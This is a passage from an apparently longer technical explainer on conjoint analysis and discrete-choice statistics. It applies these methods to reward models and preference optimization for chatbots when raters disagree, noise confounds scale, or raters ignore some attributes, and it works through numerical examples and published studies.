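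An attribute's estimated importance also depends on its number of levels, even when the end points stay the same. Green and Srinivasan reported this number-of-levels effect for price and suspected that attention caused it, but noise in the estimates can also produce part of it. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates, and these tend to fall further apart by chance when there are more levels. If an attribute has no effect, and the estimates for its levels have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the expected range is 1.1 standard errors with two levels and 2.3 with five. Collecting more data shrinks this error but would not reduce any effect of attention.

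Studies also define importance in different ways. Acharya and colleagues define it as an attribute's share of the variance in utility across the options shown. If each level in the running example appears equally often, the variances are proportional to the squared part-worths, and the shares are 76 percent for correctness, 5 percent for brevity and 19 percent for warmth. Squaring gives the largest attribute a much bigger share than the range measure does, so percentages from studies that use different definitions aren't comparable.

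### Weak preferences or noisy choices

Noise in raters' choices sets the scale of all part-worths, which can mislead analysts who compare groups. Suppose a second group of raters works in a hurry. They pick the correct answer 73 percent of the time, the brief one 56 percent and the warm one 62 percent, which gives part-worths of 1.0, 0.25 and 0.5. They may have the same preferences as the first group and choose with twice as much noise, but an analyst could conclude that they care half as much about correctness.

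Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere analyzed this problem for the logit model in 1993 and proposed a test. The analyst fits the two groups separately, then fits a joint model in which both groups share the same part-worths except for one common multiplier. If the joint model fits almost as well, there is no evidence that the groups differ in anything but noise. In this example, a multiplier of 0.5 accounts for the entire difference between the groups.

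A third group with part-worths of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 would fail the test, since no single multiplier turns 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 into those numbers. Even then, we can't tell from the choices how the groups differ. The third group may value correctness half as much as the first, or it may be twice as noisy and value brevity and warmth twice as much. The ratio of correctness to warmth (2 in the first group and 1 in the third) can be safely compared across groups, and so can importance shares, because the scale cancels out of both.

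The same ambiguity arises between individuals. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* compares several models on ten datasets and examines the argument that much of the apparent variation in people's attribute weights comes from differences in how noisy their choices are, which make all of a person's weights larger or smaller together.

### The same problem in reward models

An ordinary reward model assumes equal noise for every answer. When raters disagree about a pair, all it can do is move the two scores closer together, and an answer that some people love and others hate ends up looking mediocre. Some newer models therefore give each answer two numbers, a mean $r$ and a spread $s$. If utilities follow a normal distribution, the probability that answer 1 wins is

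$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine these means and spreads. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number, leaves every probability unchanged. For example, means of 2.0 and 1.5 with spreads of 1 give the first answer a 64 percent chance, and so do means of 4.0 and 3.0 with spreads of 2. This is the scale confound again, and because of it, one cannot tell whether a spread of 2 is large or small without an outside standard.

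Their remedy is to add judgments of single answers against two fixed thresholds, or anchors, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, which might stand for "acceptable" and "good". Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the chances of clearing each threshold. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

If the thresholds are 0 and 2, an answer that exceeds the lower one 84 percent of the time and the higher one 50 percent of the time has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so its mean is 2 and its spread is 2. An answer that exceeds the lower one 98 percent of the time and the higher one 50 percent of the time also has a mean of about 2, but its spread is only about 1. People like the two answers equally on average but disagree more about the first.

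Fang and colleagues report that their method beat the alternatives on four datasets whose raters disagreed, including HelpSteer2. They made the anchor labels by applying two cutoffs to scores from other reward models or AI judges, so the estimated spread depends partly on those scores and not only on the human disagreement it is meant to measure. Anchors from human raters would avoid this problem, but they would make two groups comparable only if both groups meant the same thing by "good".

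### The average marginal component effect

The average effect that political scientists report from randomized profiles needs no part-worths and no model of how people choose. Hainmueller and colleagues named it the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For warmth in the running example, it is the result of a thought experiment:

1. Draw an answer and an opponent at random.
2. Find the chance that the answer wins in a warm version and in a plain version, leaving everything else as it is.
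3. Take the difference, and average it over all possible answers, opponents and raters.

If all eight kinds of answer are equally likely, the AMCE is 36 percentage points for correctness, 8 for brevity and 17 for warmth. A warm answer wins 58 percent of all its contests and a plain one 42 percent. Against plain answers alone, a warm answer wins 67 percent of the time. Its overall rate is lower because half of its opponents are warm too.

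Randomization makes up for the fact that nobody can observe the same contest in both versions. If a computer assigns warmth independently of everything else, the warm and plain answers are alike in all other respects on average, so the analyst can estimate the effect of warmth by subtracting the plain answers' share of wins from the warm answers' share. The estimate is right on average whether raters add up part-worths, follow a rule of thumb or react to combinations of attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) makes the same point about the usual shortcut, a linear regression of choices on dummies, which recovers the AMCE even when attributes interact. This approach also works with many attributes. The candidate study had 186,624 possible candidates and only 1,733 pairs, far too few to study each combination separately.

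Estimates of how much each attribute counts still assume that earlier pairs don't affect later choices and that it doesn't matter which option comes first. Researchers can partly check both assumptions, for instance by comparing the first pair that people saw with the later ones. They also have to avoid stopping data collection as soon as a result looks significant. In simulations with no real effects, Molitor and colleagues found that testing after every 10 respondents, up to 2,500, produced a false positive about 35 percent of the time. Their method, which accounts for repeated testing, kept the rate below 5 percent.

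The drawback of doing without a model is that the AMCE depends on the mix of options in the study. If every answer were correct, the AMCE of warmth would rise from 17 to 23 points with the same part-worth, because correctness would no longer decide any of the comparisons. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend making all combinations equally likely by default, and they warn that researchers could exaggerate an effect by choosing a convenient mix. The method can't be used on most reward-model data, because nobody assigned warmth at random. Subtracting win rates in such data would attribute to warmth the effects of whatever else warm answers have in common.

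### When the average and the majority disagree

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of an attribute reflects both how many people want it and how strongly they want it. The AMCE can therefore be positive when most people don't want the attribute, or negative when most do, as Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*

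In a hypothetical group of five raters who always choose consistently, three prefer plain answers, but only when two answers are equally correct and equally brief. The other two prefer warm answers and put warmth above everything else. Because ties on correctness and brevity are rare, warmth lowers an answer's chance of winning by 12.5 points for each of the first three raters. It raises the chance by 50 points for each of the other two. On average, warmth raises the chance by 12.5 points, although 60 percent of the raters prefer plain answers.

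The usual reply is that the measure should include strength of preference. Nearly every rater might prefer an answer that ends with a full stop, but hardly any would let it decide a choice. Counting the raters who prefer each attribute would rank the full stop near the top, while the AMCE would put it near zero. In an election, the AMCE equals an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, which is often what researchers want to know. This reply seems right to me, but the AMCE still can't support the claim that "most voters prefer X", which requires part-worths for individuals.

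Acharya and colleagues use a neural network to estimate a respondent's part-worths, the utility they attach to each attribute level, from characteristics such as age, party and income. The part-worths then enter an ordinary additive logit model. They applied this method to a study in which 1,191 people chose between hypothetical candidates. The average effect of a candidate's gender was close to zero, yet 83 percent of respondents had part-worths that favored women. This preference was weak, as gender accounted for only about 3 percent of the variance in utility, compared with 66 percent for the candidate's policy agenda.

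The 83 percent figure is rough. The average part-worth for a male candidate was −0.11, with a 95 percent interval from −0.24 to 0.01, and the group averages in favor of women ranged only from 0.03 to 0.19. An error of 0.1 in the overall average would change the sign of many respondents' estimates, and no formal method yet exists for putting an interval around such a percentage.

### Asking people for their weights

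Asking people directly how much each attribute matters would be easier, but the question is incomplete unless it says how much the attribute varies. A rater who says that correctness is very important may be thinking of an invented court case or of a misspelled name. People can also call every attribute important, because the question doesn't make them trade one off against another. PRISM's average ratings for being well written, factual and safe are 35, 34 and 31 percent of their sum, which hardly distinguishes the three.

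Stated weights can still work well when the questions force people to compare, as the success of Srinivasan and Netzer's adaptive questionnaire suggests.

In a study of tax preferences, 2,000 American respondents each chose one plan from each of eight pairs, with every plan setting rates for six income brackets. The same respondents also answered questions about their ideal rates. Acharya and colleagues inferred from the choices how much more each person favored high rates on the rich than on the poor. Among the 401 people who had stated an ideal rate for both the top and the bottom bracket, the correlation between inferred and stated preferences was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the measure. They consider this strong for political psychology, but one measure still accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in the other. This could happen even if everyone reported their preferences accurately,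 because the method gives identical part-worths to any two people with the same recorded characteristics, and their stated rates may well differ.

### Additive and neural models

All the part-worths so far come from a weighted sum, which misses interactions between attributes unless the analyst adds them by hand. *ConjointNet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks to look for them. One version learns to compress each option's description into two numbers, without using any choice data, and then predicts choices from those numbers. The other adds a network's output $f(x)$ to the ordinary weighted sum $U(x)$ to get the utility of option $x$.

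The first version was tested on the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people decide which pedestrians a self-driving car should spare, and the second on choices between cars. AUC in the table is the chance that a model scores a randomly picked positive case higher than a randomly picked negative one.

| | Accuracy, additive | Accuracy, ConjointNet | AUC, additive | AUC, ConjointNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
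| Moral Machine | 0.719 | 0.789 | 0.779 | 0.850 |
| Cars | 0.618 | 0.688 | 0.659 | 0.661 |

Accuracy rose by seven percentage points in both tests, but only the Moral Machine result is convincing. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the cutoff above which a score counts as a "yes". AUC barely changed in the car test, so the network ranked the cases about as well as the additive model did, and most of its gain probably came from a better cutoff. The additive model also had no interaction terms, so the Moral Machine result shows that interactions matter in those dilemmas, but not how well a conjoint model with a few well-chosen interactions would have done. Choosing them isn't easy, because Zhang and colleagues count more than 11,000 possible three-way interactions in that dataset.

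The networks are less useful for estimating how much each attribute counts. The first version takes both options as input together, so neither option has its own utility to divide into part-worths. The second version keeps the weighted sum, but its part-worths are no longer identified unless $f$ is restricted. For example, a part-worth of 1.0 for warmth predicts the same choices as a part-worth of 0.6 with a network that adds the other 0.4.

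The network of Acharya and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't take the attributes as input and only determines how part-worths vary between people. Its weakness is that it assumes additivity. As a check, they compare the average effects implied by their model with AMCEs estimated without it, and the two nearly match. This match is weaker evidence for additivity than it looks, because maximum likelihood already makes the predicted wins for each attribute match the observed ones, so even an additive logit that misses an interaction would come close to the right averages.

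Flexible models may also gain the most from capturing differences between people. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) applied an existing network, pretrained on many artificial prediction tasks, to households' repeated yogurt purchases. The network predicted poorly when applied directly. After Liu and Zhang reworked the data, it outperformed hierarchical Bayes, marketing's standard method for estimating individual part-worths, and ran 16 times faster. Most of the improvement came from giving the network information about which consumer was choosing, and much less came from how they presented the competing brands. They still recommend the classical models for interpretation, since their network predicts purchases without producing part-worths.

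## Allowing for people who want different things

Suppose that half the raters give warmth a part-worth of +2 and the other half give it −2. When two answers differ only in warmth, the first half pick the warm one 88 percent of the time and the second half pick it 12 percent of the time. Warm answers win half of these comparisons overall, so a logit model that pools everyone's choices gives warmth a part-worth of zero, just as it would if nobody cared about warmth.

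Pooling also distorts the estimates for attributes on which people agree. Suppose all these raters value correctness at 2.0. If both answers have the same tone, the correct one wins 88 percent of the time. If the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is warm, those who like warmth pick the correct one 50 percent of the time and the others pick it 98 percent of the time, so it wins 74 percent overall. The pooled model has to fit both figures with a single part-worth for correctness, which falls somewhere between 1.05 and 2.0. Because the raters disagree about warmth, the model underestimates how much they value correctness.

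### Latent classes

One remedy is to assume that the population consists of a few latent classes, unobserved groups whose members share the same part-worths. *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure* (Kamakura and Russell, 1989) used this idea to divide shoppers into segments that differed in both brand preference and price sensitivity, and applied it to competition between national brands and private labels.

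The analyst sets the number of classes, $K$. Class $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the population and has part-worths $\beta_k$. If $y_{it}$ is person $i$'s choice in question $t$, the likelihood of all the choices is

$$L = \prod_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_t P(y_{it} \mid \beta_k)$$

The inner product covers all of one person's choices, because a person stays in the same class throughout. The data must therefore record who made each choice.

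Analysts could fit a separate logit to each class if they knew who belonged to it. Since they don't, they can use the expectation-maximization algorithm (EM), which alternates between estimating the memberships and estimating the part-worths. Suppose four raters each judge four pairs that differ only in warmth, and pick the warmer answer 4, 3, 1 and 0 times. Together they pick it in 8 of 16 judgments, so the pooled part-worth is zero. The analyst starts from a guess of two equally large classes with part-worths of +1 and −1.

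The expectation step calculates the probability that each rater belongs to each class:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_t P(y_{it}\mid\beta_k)}{\sum_{l} \pi_l \prod_t P(y_{it}\mid\beta_l)}$$

With these starting values, each warm choice multiplies a rater's odds of being in the warm class by $e$, and each plain choice divides them by $e$. The rater with three warm choices and one plain one has odds of $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88. The four raters' probabilities are 0.98, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.02.

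The maximization step then updates the classes. The new share of the warm class is the average of the four probabilities, which is still 0.5. To update its part-worth, the algorithm weights each rater's choices by that rater's probability of belonging to the class. Warm answers get 6.7 of the class's 8 weighted choices, or 84 percent, so the new part-worth is the log-odds of 84 percent, 1.63. The other class's part-worth moves to −1.63. After a few more rounds, the part-worths settle at about ±1.9.

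The result depends on the starting guess. If both classes start at zero, every membership probability stays at 0.5 and the algorithm never separates the classes. Analysts therefore run it from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

More classes never fit worse, so the number of classes can't be chosen by fit alone. A common criterion is the Bayesian information criterion,

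$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln L + q \ln n$$

where $q$ is the number of estimated quantities, $n$ is the sample size and a lower value is better. In the example, going from one class to two raises $\ln L$ from −11.1 to −8.8 and $q$ from 1 to 3. If $n$ counts the four raters, BIC falls from 23.6 to 21.7 and favors two classes. If $n$ counts the 16 choices, BIC rises from 25.0 to 25.8 and favors one. Even this standard criterion needs a judgment about what counts as an observation.

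The analyst can also fix some part-worths in advance, for instance by setting those for warmth to zero in one class to represent people who ignore it.

### A continuous spread of preferences

Mixed logit does away with classes and lets part-worths vary continuously according to a distribution $f(\beta)$. The probability that a randomly drawn person chooses A over B is then an average over the whole population:

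$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int \sigma(\beta \cdot d)\, f(\beta)\, d\beta$$

where $d$ lists the attribute differences between A and B. The integral usually has no exact solution, so the computer draws many sets of part-worths from $f$, calculates the probability for each and takes the mean. When people make several choices, it averages the probability of each person's whole sequence.

The analyst chooses the shape of $f$, typically a normal distribution, and estimates its mean and spread from the data. The chosen shape can mislead. The split raters have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A normal distribution with these values correctly implies that people disagree about warmth, but it puts 20 percent of them between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are none.

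### Estimating each person's weights

Hierarchical Bayes uses the same kind of population distribution to estimate each person's part-worths. Goeken, Kurz and Steiner say in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Choice Models* that most analysts assume a normal distribution by default. The computer draws plausible part-worths for each person, given that person's choices and the current population distribution. It then draws a new population mean and spread, given everyone's part-worths. After thousands of rounds of these two steps, the average of a person's draws is the estimate of their part-worths.

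For a single attribute, the result is approximately a weighted average:

$$\hat\beta_i \approx w_i\, b_i + (1-w_i)\,\mu, \qquad w_i = \frac{v}{v+s_i^2}$$

Here $b_i$ is the estimate from person $i$'s choices alone, $s_i$ is its standard error, and $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of part-worths in the population. People who made few choices have a large $s_i$, so the method pulls their estimates strongly towards the population mean.

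Suppose warmth has a mean part-worth of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and one rater picks the plain answer in 9 of 12 pairs that differ only in warmth. Taken alone, these choices give a part-worth of −1.1 with a standard error of 0.67, so $w$ is 0.36 and the final estimate is +0.24. This means the rater is estimated to slightly prefer warm answers despite mostly choosing plain ones. With 90 plain choices out of 120, $w$ would be 0.85 and the estimate −0.78. The pull towards the mean reduces error on average, but it also makes members of a small minority look more like everybody else until they have made enough choices.

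Using information about the population makes individual estimates possible even when people answer fewer questions than there are part-worths, as in the conjoint studies of the 1980s that had 16 judgments for 17 unknowns.

### Discrete or continuous

Andrews, Ansari and Currim (2002), in *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, compared hierarchical Bayes with latent class models (also called finite mixture models) on simulated data, where the true part-worths are known. Each dataset had 150 artificial consumers who rated 18 or 27 products with six attributes at three levels. The consumers came from two or three clusters, with some variation inside each. The researchers also varied the size of the clusters, the distance between them, whether the variation inside them was normal or skewed, and how noisy the ratings were. This gave 128 conditions, with one dataset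 for each.

The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in individual part-worths. The true part-worths had a standard deviation of 1.13.

| | Latent classes | Hierarchical Bayes | Separate regression per person | One pooled regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| Noise is 5% of rating variance | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.14 |
| Noise is 35% of rating variance | 0.31 | 0.41 | 1.17 | 1.13 |

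Hierarchical Bayes and latent classes were both far better than pooling, and the overall difference between them was not statistically significant. Hierarchical Bayes did better with clean data, and latent classes did better with noisy data. The separate regressions fitted noise, "explaining" 81 percent of the variance in ratings when only 65 percent was predictable.

Andrews and colleagues were surprised that latent classes did so well for individuals. The model estimates a person's part-worths by averaging those of the classes, weighted by the membership probabilities, so nobody's estimated preference can be more extreme than that of the most extreme class. This compressed the estimates, which had an average range of 2.0, compared with 2.9 for hierarchical Bayes and 3.2 for the true values. Hierarchical Bayes is therefore better for finding the people whom a product or a chatbot serves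 worst, even where the average errors are the same.

The simulation is limited because all 128 conditions contained clusters, which favors latent classes, and because the consumers gave ratings, which contain more information than choices between pairs. However, Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg (2004) cite other studies that also found at best minor practical differences. Analysts can also combine the approaches with a mixture of normal distributions, which allows for distinct clusters and variation within them. Chen et al. (2017), in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argue that a full account of consumers' preferences needs both.

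### Classes that aren't groups

When a model finds two classes, it is risky to treat them as two kinds of people, such as "warmth seekers" and "plain speakers", because a model can find several classes in a population that has no clusters. In the same simulation, Andrews and colleagues also generated 16 datasets from a single population with no clusters. BIC selected one class for only four of them and several classes for the other 12. Across all 144 datasets, it selected the wrong number 49 times, and every time it selected too many. A latent class model assumes that all members of a class have identical part-worths, so it needs extra classes to cover a continuous spread.

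Allowing for variation within classes doesn't solve the problem if the population is skewed. The psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed this in 2003 for growth mixture models, which sort people by how they change over time. In the running example, suppose most raters give warmth a part-worth near 0.5, and a thinning tail of raters stretches up to 4. Two normal curves, a narrow one for the bulk and a wide one for the tail, fit this shape much better than one, so the fit statistics favor two classes even though no gap separates the raters. *Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* points out that researchers use mixtures both to find subgroups and to approximate oddly shaped distributions, and rely on the same fit statistics in both cases. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether they have found subgroups or only approximated the shape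 of the distribution.

Factor analysts face a related ambiguity, which Peter Molenaar and Alexander von Eye described in 1994. Suppose raters score how much they like greetings, encouragement and emoji in an answer, and rater $i$'s score on item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m_j + \lambda_j z_i + e_{ij}$$

where $m_j$ is the item's average, $z_i$ is the rater's hidden taste for warmth, $\lambda_j$ is the item's loading on it, and $e_{ij}$ is independent noise. The covariance between items $j$ and $k$ is $\lambda_j\lambda_k \text{Var}(z)$. If $z$ is +1 for half the raters and −1 for the rest, there are two classes. If $z$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1, there is one continuous factor. The variance of $z$ is 1 in both cases, so all the covariances are the same.

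This generalizes because the average profiles of two classes lie on a line, those of three on a plane, and so on. A model with $K-1$ factors can therefore reproduce the covariances of any model with $K$ classes. Telling the two kinds of model apart requires information beyond covariances, such as a gap in the middle of the distribution, but noise in the scores tends to fill such gaps.

For some purposes it doesn't matter which model is right. In simulations of growth models, Sterba and Bauer (2014) found that class models and continuous models recovered the effects of predictors about equally well, regardless of which had generated the data. But it matters to a company that wants to build one chatbot per class, because the boundary between two classes may run through the middle of a continuous population.

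### What a pooled reward model learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a pooled reward model's scores measure when raters differ in ways nobody recorded. They proved that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. This is because maximum likelihood matches each answer's predicted wins to its actual wins, and a higher-scoring answer always has more predicted wins.

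Ranking answers by Borda count can give a different order from ranking them by average utility. In the paper's example, students use a chatbot for advice on college admissions. Most come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, but the others badly need the information. Suppose 80 percent of students lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20 percent gain 10. The average student gains 1.2 units. But under the logit model, the answer that mentions the grant wins only 42 percent of comparisons with one that doesn't, so the reward model favors leaving it out.

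The two rankings match if disagreement among raters is independent and equally distributed for every answer, but they can diverge when some answers are more polarizing than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. Builders who want that ranking need more than anonymous comparisons, though it isn't necessarily the right goal, since average utility gives a lot of influence to people with extreme preferences.

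Builders can at least detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave every answer a mean and a spread, and calculated how much of the total variance in utility came from differences between the means. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. Multiplying all means and spreads by the same number doesn't change this share, so it isn't affected by the scale ambiguity that Fang and colleagues proved for such models. However, a low share could mean either that raters disagree with each other or that individual raters waver.

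### When pairs can't reveal who disagrees

In many cases no amount of pairwise data can settle that question. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, which appeared in its final form in 2026, give a short proof. Suppose each rater makes a single comparison, half of them have part-worths $\beta$, and the other half have exactly the opposite ones, $-\beta$. For any pair of answers,

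$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta\cdot d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta\cdot d) = \tfrac12$$

because $\sigma(-x) = 1-\sigma(x)$. Every comparison splits evenly, whether the two halves value warmth at ±2, at ±5 or not at all.

This proof only works if raters disagree about everything, including whether correct answers are better than wrong ones. If they all value correctness at 2.0 and disagree only about warmth, their disagreement changes the win rates. As calculated above, a correct answer beats a wrong one 88 percent of the time when the tones match, but 74 percent when they differ. If all raters were indifferent to warmth, both figures would be 88 percent. The gap is only weak evidence of disagreement, though, because it would also appear if raters who were indifferent to warmth found it harder to compare answers in different tones.

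Chidambaram and colleagues solve this by letting raters choose among three answers. Suppose one answer is plain and two are warm, and they are otherwise equally good. Raters who are indifferent to warmth choose the plain answer 33 percent of the time. If half the raters value warmth at +2 and half at −2, those who like warmth choose the plain answer 6 percent of the time and those who dislike it 79 percent, or 43 percent overall. If the values are +5 and −5, the overall figure is 50 percent. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem by the econometrician Jeremy Fox and colleagues to show that one such choice per person can identify the whole distribution of part-worths, given unlimited raters and sufficiently varied answers assigned independently of the raters' preferences.

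The theorem also assumes that the logit model is correct, but the model is wrong for near-copies. If the two warm answers were almost the same, the plain answer's share would rise towards 50 percent even if every rater were indifferent to warmth.

Another solution is to collect many comparisons from each rater, which identifies the rater's own part-worths. Each rater has to make at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as there are part-worths. If the choice probabilities were known exactly, three comparisons would be enough for correctness, brevity and warmth, but a network with thousands of features would need thousands from every rater.

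Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, drop the logit model and consider one pair of answers at a time. An even split could then come from raters who all waver, from two camps that never waver, or from raters who have no preference but had to pick an answer. Asking the same people again separates settled disagreement from wavering. In the ±2 example, two different raters disagree about a pair 50 percent of the time, while one rater who judges it twice gives conflicting answers only 21 percent of the time. If everyone were indifferent, both figures would be 50 percent. Researchers can find out how many raters have no preference only by offering "no preference" as an option.

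Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, and it assumes that a rater's first and second answers to a question are linked only by the rater's preferences. If raters remember their first answers and repeat them, indecision would look like settled disagreement. Still, repeating some questions takes little extra effort, and some conjoint studies already do it to check whether respondents are paying attention.

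### Mixtures of reward functions

Where the data identify different kinds of raters, a builder can fit several reward functions. Chidambaram and colleagues adapted expectation-maximization to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They start with several copies of a chatbot. The expectation step estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each copy's group, and the maximization step trains each copy on all the comparisons, weighted by these probabilities.

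One of their tests used artificial raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each rater made one choice. For the two opposite groups, the best copy predicted preferences with 52 and 55 percent accuracy when raters chose between two options, and with 58 percent for both groups when they chose among three. Separate models trained on far more data, with the true groups known, reached 76 and 77 percent. The third option improved accuracy, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the separate models remained.

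In the other test, each artificial rater answered 32 survey questions in line with opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. Average accuracy across the four countries was 73.5 percent with the mixture and 73.0 percent with a single model. The mixture's margins in favor of the right answers were wider, but a gain of half a percentage point in accuracy is little reason to train and run several chatbots in a case like this.

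EM is also riskier with neural networks than with a few part-worths. A large network can memorize the choices of whichever raters it starts with, and will then seem to explain them well. When *BA-DPO* (2026) used EM as a baseline, it split each rater's choices into two halves. In each round it trained the networks on one half and estimated memberships from the other, then swapped the halves for the next round.

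Other methods correspond to the continuous models. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO as averaging choice probabilities over a learned distribution of people's sensitivity to differences between answers, which makes it closely related to mixed logit. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar, Wan and colleagues infer a hidden variable for each user and feed it into the reward model. Low-rank models describe each rater as a combination of a few shared preference patterns.

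A company that offers everyone the same chatbot still has to combine the groups' preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues minimize the largest regret, which is the most any group loses compared with a chatbot trained for that group alone. In the survey test, this cut the worst group's regret to 1.73, from 3.18 with a single pooled model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) instead aims for the highest average reward across types of users, and finds that even a little information about the raters improves results substantially. The choice between these goals affects which users the chatbot serves best, and spurious classes can affect this too. The first rule ignores group size, so if a model splits the tail of a skewed population into its own class, that tail gets as much protection as the majority.

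## Checking which attributes people ignored

People often choose without taking one or more of the displayed attributes into account, which is called attribute non-attendance. For example, a student might pick the flat nearest to campus and never look at the floor plan. The models described so far assume that people weigh every attribute they see, even if some people give it little weight.

Suppose half the raters ignore warmth and the other half give it a part-worth of 2.0. When two answers differ only in warmth, the raters who ignore it pick the warmer one 50 percent of the time and the others pick it 88 percent of the time, so warmer answers win 69 percent of the comparisons. The pooled part-worth is the log-odds of 69 percent, which is 0.80. No rater has this part-worth, and it is lower than the average of the two groups, 1.0.

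The harm from this error depends on why people ignored warmth. If they would enjoy a warm answer but were hurrying through the task, a chatbot built on the 0.80 gives everyone less warmth than they want. If they don't care about warmth, only the other half get less than they want.

### Why people ignore attributes

The usual explanation is that comparing options on six attributes is tiring, so people concentrate on two or three and skip the rest. But people may also skip an attribute because it is irrelevant to them, like a traveller without a laptop who doesn't check whether the train has wifi. Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013), in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, asked German tourists choosing between Danish fishing sites why they had ignored attributes. According to Heidenreich, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *Decision heuristic or preference?*,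 between 13 and 84 percent of those who ignored attributes did so because the attributes were unimportant to them. Alemu and colleagues conclude that analysts shouldn't automatically give an ignored attribute a weight of zero.

The design of the survey can also lead people to ignore attributes. A student who sees a flat beside the campus for $200 a month may not believe the rent and may choose based on the other attributes. If all the rents lie between $800 and $810, hardly anyone will compare them. People also ignore attributes in protest. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, mention a study in which respondents disregarded cost because they refused to trade off the environment against money.

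### Asking people, or inferring it from their choices

The simplest way to detect non-attendance is to ask respondents afterwards which attributes they ignored. Early studies then set each respondent's part-worths for those attributes to zero. However, people don't always know how they decided, and later researchers found that respondents' choices often depended on attributes they said they had ignored.

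Researchers can also infer non-attendance from the choices alone, using a latent class model with some part-worths fixed at zero. Three attributes, each either used or ignored, give eight patterns. The table shows them for the running example, assuming 10 percent of raters ignore correctness, 50 percent ignore brevity and 30 percent ignore warmth.

| Correctness | Brevity | Warmth | Share of raters |
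|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 31.5% |
| 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 31.5% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.5% |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5% |

Raters with the last pattern choose at random. An attribute has the same part-worth in every class that uses it, so the classes differ only in which part-worths are zero.

Each share in the table is a product of three probabilities. For example, the share of raters who use all three attributes is $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.315$. With this shortcut, the analyst estimates one probability per attribute instead of one share per pattern, so six attributes require six numbers instead of 63. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that raters who ignore one attribute are no more likely than others to ignore another, which is doubtful if some raters are in a hurry.

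As an example of how the model sorts people, suppose a rater judges eight pairs that differ only in warmth, and raters who use warmth give it a part-worth of 2.0. A rater who ignores warmth is 32 times as likely as one who uses it to pick the warm answer exactly four times, while a rater who uses warmth is 13 times as likely as one who ignores it to pick the warm answer exactly seven times.

In *Investigating attribute non-attendance and its consequences in choice experiments*, Lagarde (2012) used a model of this type to study how health workers in Ghana might react to changes in clinical guidelines. Fewer than 3 percent considered every attribute, and most looked at only one or two. Allowing for this improved the model's fit and changed some of the part-worths, but the model predicted the same choice probabilities as a standard one. Analysts may therefore not need to account for non-attendance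 if they only want to forecast choices, but they do if they want to know what people value.

### Weak preferences that look like none

The main objection to these results is that the zero-weight class can also include people who care only a little about an attribute. A rater with a part-worth of 0.3 for warmth picks the warm answer 57 percent of the time, or four or five times out of eight. If the only classes have part-worths of 0 and 2.0, the model will usually put this rater in the class that ignores warmth.

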